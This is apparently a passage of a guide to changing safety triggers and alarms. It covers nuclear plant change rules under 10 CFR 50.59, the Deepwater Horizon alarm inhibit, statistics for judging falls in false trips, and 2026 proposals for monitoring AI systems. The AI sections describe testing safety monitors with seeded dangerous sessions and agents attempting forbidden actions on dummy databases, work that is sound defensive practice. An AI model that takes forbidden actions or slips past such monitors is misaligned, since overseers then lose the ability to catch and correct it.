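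The owner should write this condition before the results arrive, because people who have worked on a change may find reasons to keep it. The team assessing version 7 of TCAS kept its reversal feature even though early simulation results were worse with it. Staff should also practise the rollback, which may reveal that nobody saved the old settings.

### What a US nuclear plant may change by itself

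Under 10 CFR 50.59, a US nuclear plant may make some changes without asking the NRC first. The eCFR text, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or the evaluation showing that the function will work. Retiring a trigger or rewriting a procedure can therefore count as a change.

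The plant needs a licence amendment if the change would alter its technical specifications, which are operating requirements incorporated in the licence. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident that the plant's safety analysis report covers
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety
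- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that keeps radioactive fission products in
- depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes, with some exceptions

The table applies the rule to some typical corrections. Details of the plant could change the answers.

| Correction | Likely route |
|---|---|
| Replace a failed circuit card with an identical one | No change in the rule's sense |
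| Add a display that shows when one channel has already tripped | The plant can probably approve it after an evaluation |
| Move a threshold that the technical specifications set | Licence amendment |
| Remove an automatic action that the safety analysis relies on | Probably a licence amendment |
| Have operators close valves that used to close automatically | Depends on the specifications and the criteria; Nine Mile Point asked for an amendment |

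When a plant approves its own change, it must write down why no amendment was necessary. It keeps records of changes to the facility until the licence ends and records of changes to procedures for five years. It must also send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore first read about a change up to two years after the plant made it, so independent approval within the plant matters more.

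Small changes can also add up. Under the rule, the safety analysis report counts as including the changes from earlier evaluations, even before the plant publishes the next update. This keeps each evaluation current, but the plant then measures each increase in risk from a baseline that contains the previous increases. If 20 changes each made a malfunction 2% more likely (an invented figure), the total increase would be about 49%. A plant should keep a running total of these increases for each safety function.

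The rule gives no number for "more than minimal". The NRC proposed a large package of regulatory reforms on 1 July 2026, according to its press release (NRC, 2026). The proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let plants use a quantitative risk model to judge increases in accident frequency and in the likelihood of a malfunction. The model would estimate how much the change affected the frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactivity. It would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC would need to have accepted it in an earlier application. The plant would also have to maintain its safety margins and layers of defence, and the other criteria would still apply.

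A risk model could help with needless shutdowns, because removing a trip makes some accidents more likely and others less likely, and the model can weigh the two. But the result would depend on what the model assumed about operators and shared failures, so an independent reviewer should check those assumptions.

The NRC also proposed to let plants change some methods of analysis without prior approval, under an approved programme for checking that their computer models are credible. A more accurate model could show that an old threshold was either stricter than necessary or too loose, and a plant that adopts a new model should act on either result.

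These changes to 10 CFR 50.59 are proposals. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC has finalised a different rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects. The agency called it "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" following the executive order behind the reforms, so it had presumably not adopted the 50.59 changes by then.

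### Temporary bypasses and Deepwater Horizon

Staff often bypass a trigger while they wait for a repair. A bypassed trigger cannot respond to a real hazard, so the danger grows with the length of the bypass. A year-long bypass leaves a plant without that protection for 1,095 times as long as one that lasts an eight-hour shift.

Every bypass needs a substitute protection and an expiry time. The substitute might be another instrument or a person with no other duties, and staff should test it before they switch the trigger off. Ideally the trigger switches itself back on at the expiry time unless someone renews the bypass, and each renewal should need approval from a more senior person. The outgoing shift should show the incoming shift a list of all current bypasses.

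The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, and eleven of its crew died. According to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010), the rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told a federal panel that July that the fire and gas alarm had been set to "inhibited" for a year so that false alarms would not wake the workers.

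The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes a narrower bypass, also based on Williams's account, in a passage quoted in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*. He said it was standard practice to inhibit certain gas detectors, which meant the control panel would still show the gas but no alarm would sound.

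Others disputed how much the inhibit had switched off. Transocean, the rig's owner, released statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. The gCaptain trade commentary *Critical Alarms* says inhibited alarms still sounded for the people on watch on the bridge, and that only the automatic steps were off. These accounts could both be true, because some detectors may have worked normally and a person can sound an alarm by hand.

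According to the Coast Guard, a person had to notice the panel and then warn everyone else, in place of the automatic alarm. According to the commentary, this was adequate because two people were on watch on the bridge and others were monitoring alarms elsewhere. But a large gas release can set off many detectors at once, so the watch may be busiest when the crew most needs a warning. gCaptain's review also lists the crew's failure to follow the rig's emergency notification procedures among the investigation's key findings. Relying on a person was therefore a weak substitute, although this doesn't prove that an automatic alarm would have saved anyone.

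The reasons for the inhibit don't justify its scope either. gCaptain's review mentions smoke in the welding shop and steam from showers, which a sensor might mistake for smoke. Those are reasons to change the smoke detectors in particular rooms, but they don't explain inhibiting a combustible gas detector. If single gas detectors were giving false alarms, the general alarm could have stayed automatic whenever two of them detected gas.

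Williams said he had reported the inhibit to his supervisors, who told him they had orders to leave it in place. Since they already knew about it, merely requiring a record of it would not have ended it. An expiry date would at least have forced someone to justify it again.

### Whether the false alarms really fell

Suppose a trigger gave 12 false trips in the year before a change and six in the year after. The number has halved, but it might have done so by chance. If nothing changed and the trips are independent, each of the 18 was equally likely to fall in either year, as with a coin toss. For a trips before and b after, in periods of equal length, the chance that b or fewer fall in the later period is

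P = [C(a+b, 0) + C(a+b, 1) + … + C(a+b, b)] / 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trips out of n. For 12 and six, this is 31,180 / 262,144, or about 12%. The table shows other results after a year with 12 trips.

| False trips in the following year | Chance of a count this low if nothing changed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 25% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 3 | 2% |

The 12% is the chance of getting the same result if the change had no effect, not the chance that the change failed. A change that works can also look unconvincing after a year. If the true rate fell from 12 trips a year to six, there would be only about a 29% chance of four or fewer trips in the following year.

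Counting trips over a longer period makes it easier to tell a real change from chance. A fall from 24 trips in two years to 12 in the next two is also a halving, but the chance of that happening without a real change is only about 3%. The periods also have to be comparable. If the plant ran for only half of the second year, a fall from 12 trips to six would mean that the rate had not changed.

### Regression to the mean

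The calculation above assumes that nobody chose the first period because it was bad. But people usually make a change after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be better whether or not they change anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The earlier example of 60 protection units shows how large the effect can be. Of these, 57 were healthy and averaged 0.5 false trips a year, while three were faulty and averaged two. The units that reach three or more trips in a year average about 3.4 that year, and would average about 1.3 the next year even without repair. A manager who gave them all a useless repair would therefore see trips fall by more than 60%.

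On the cruise ship where alarms fell by 21% in a week, the work targeted the ten most frequent alarms, so some of the fall may have come from regression to the mean or calmer seas. Engineers can reduce this problem by leaving the bad period out of the baseline. They can also compare the changed units with similar unchanged ones. The best comparison comes from changing the flagged units in stages and choosing at random which to change first. Regression and the weather should affect both groups equally, so a difference between them is much better evidence that the change worked than a fall in alarms alone.

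### Alarms that move to another trigger

A false alarm may disappear from one trigger and appear on another. In an invented example, engineers added a filter to a low-flow trip.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| False trips on low flow | 12 | 6 |
| False trips on low water level | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

Counting only the low-flow trip would show a 50% improvement, but the reactor still shut down almost as often. The filter may have hidden brief drops in flow until they affected the water level, as the dampers did at Brunswick. Reviewers should therefore count the false alarms from every trigger that monitors the same process.

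A change can also shift the burden of false alarms to people. An AI monitor that asks the user for permission instead of blocking commands will record fewer blocks, but the user may face more interruptions. The follow-up should measure the time everyone spends on false alarms as well as the number of automatic actions.

### Checking for misses with seeded events

None of these counts can show whether the change made the system miss real dangers. To check, staff have to create events that should set off the trigger, known as seeded events. At a plant, a technician can apply a test signal to a sensor. For an AI monitor, a tester can insert a recorded dangerous session or have an agent attempt a forbidden action on a dummy database.

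The tests before approval show whether the new setting can catch such cases, and seeded events after the change show whether the installed trigger still catches them in daily use. If the reviewers don't know which flags are seeded, these events also test whether people respond, because a working trigger can still fail to prevent harm if a reviewer closes its flag unread.

Running the old and new settings on the same seeded events makes small losses easier to find. If the company has only raised a threshold, any event where the results differ is one that the old setting caught and the new one missed. If the new setting loses 5% of dangerous cases, 100 independent seeded events have a 99.4% chance of including at least one such case.

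Seeded events need their own safeguards. NORAD's 1979 false alarm began when test data entered the live computers. Someone on duty must know about each test and be able to stop it, and records should label seeded events so that nobody counts them as real demands.

A company can also check a change to its monitor against the incidents that people report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That study covered production incidents in general, so the figure does not measure how often monitors miss dangerous behaviour. If people report a larger share of incidents after a company loosens its monitor, the company should investigate whether the change caused the increase.

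### The 2026 proposals for AI monitors

In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues presented a workshop paper that includes guidelines for monitoring AI systems after release, which they describe as starting points, not final specifications. They had found monitoring and reporting practices inconsistent. In their survey of 11 developers' published policies, only about half indicated a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents.

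Several of their guidelines concern false alarms directly:

- Companies should define and document how many false positives (false alarms) and false negatives (misses) they will tolerate, and record how many occur.
- They should recalibrate thresholds at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after events such as model updates, changes to safety filters or large shifts in the data. They should log and validate each decision.
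- They may group and prioritise alerts to reduce the number that people see, but the rules for suppressing alerts must be open to audit. They must not hide alerts in high-severity categories or suppress new types of anomaly.

Writing down a tolerance for both errors prevents a company from claiming success on false alarms alone. But misses don't appear in the alert log, so the company should also write down how it will measure them. For example, it might accept one false flag per 1,000 safe sessions and a miss rate of 5%, and check the miss rate with fresh seeded events.

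Recalibrating on a schedule is more doubtful. By the earlier table, ruling out a miss rate above 5% takes 59 catches out of 59. But a monitor with a true miss rate of 2%, well within the tolerance, would catch all 59 only about 30% of the time. If the company ran this test on such a monitor every month and adjusted the threshold after any miss, it would make a needless change in about seven months out of ten. Each change would bring new risks and restart the before-and-after comparison. It would be better to test the monitor on a schedule and recalibrate it only if the combined results of several tests show it is outside the tolerance.

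Testing after every model update is easier to justify, because an update can suddenly change a monitor's errors. A company that rents its monitor may not hear about an update, but it can run the same small set of cases every day and compare the results. If cases the monitor had flagged for weeks now pass, the supplier has probably changed something. The company should keep this fixed set separate from the fresh cases it uses to estimate the miss rate, since a supplier that sees the same cases every day could end up training the monitor on them.
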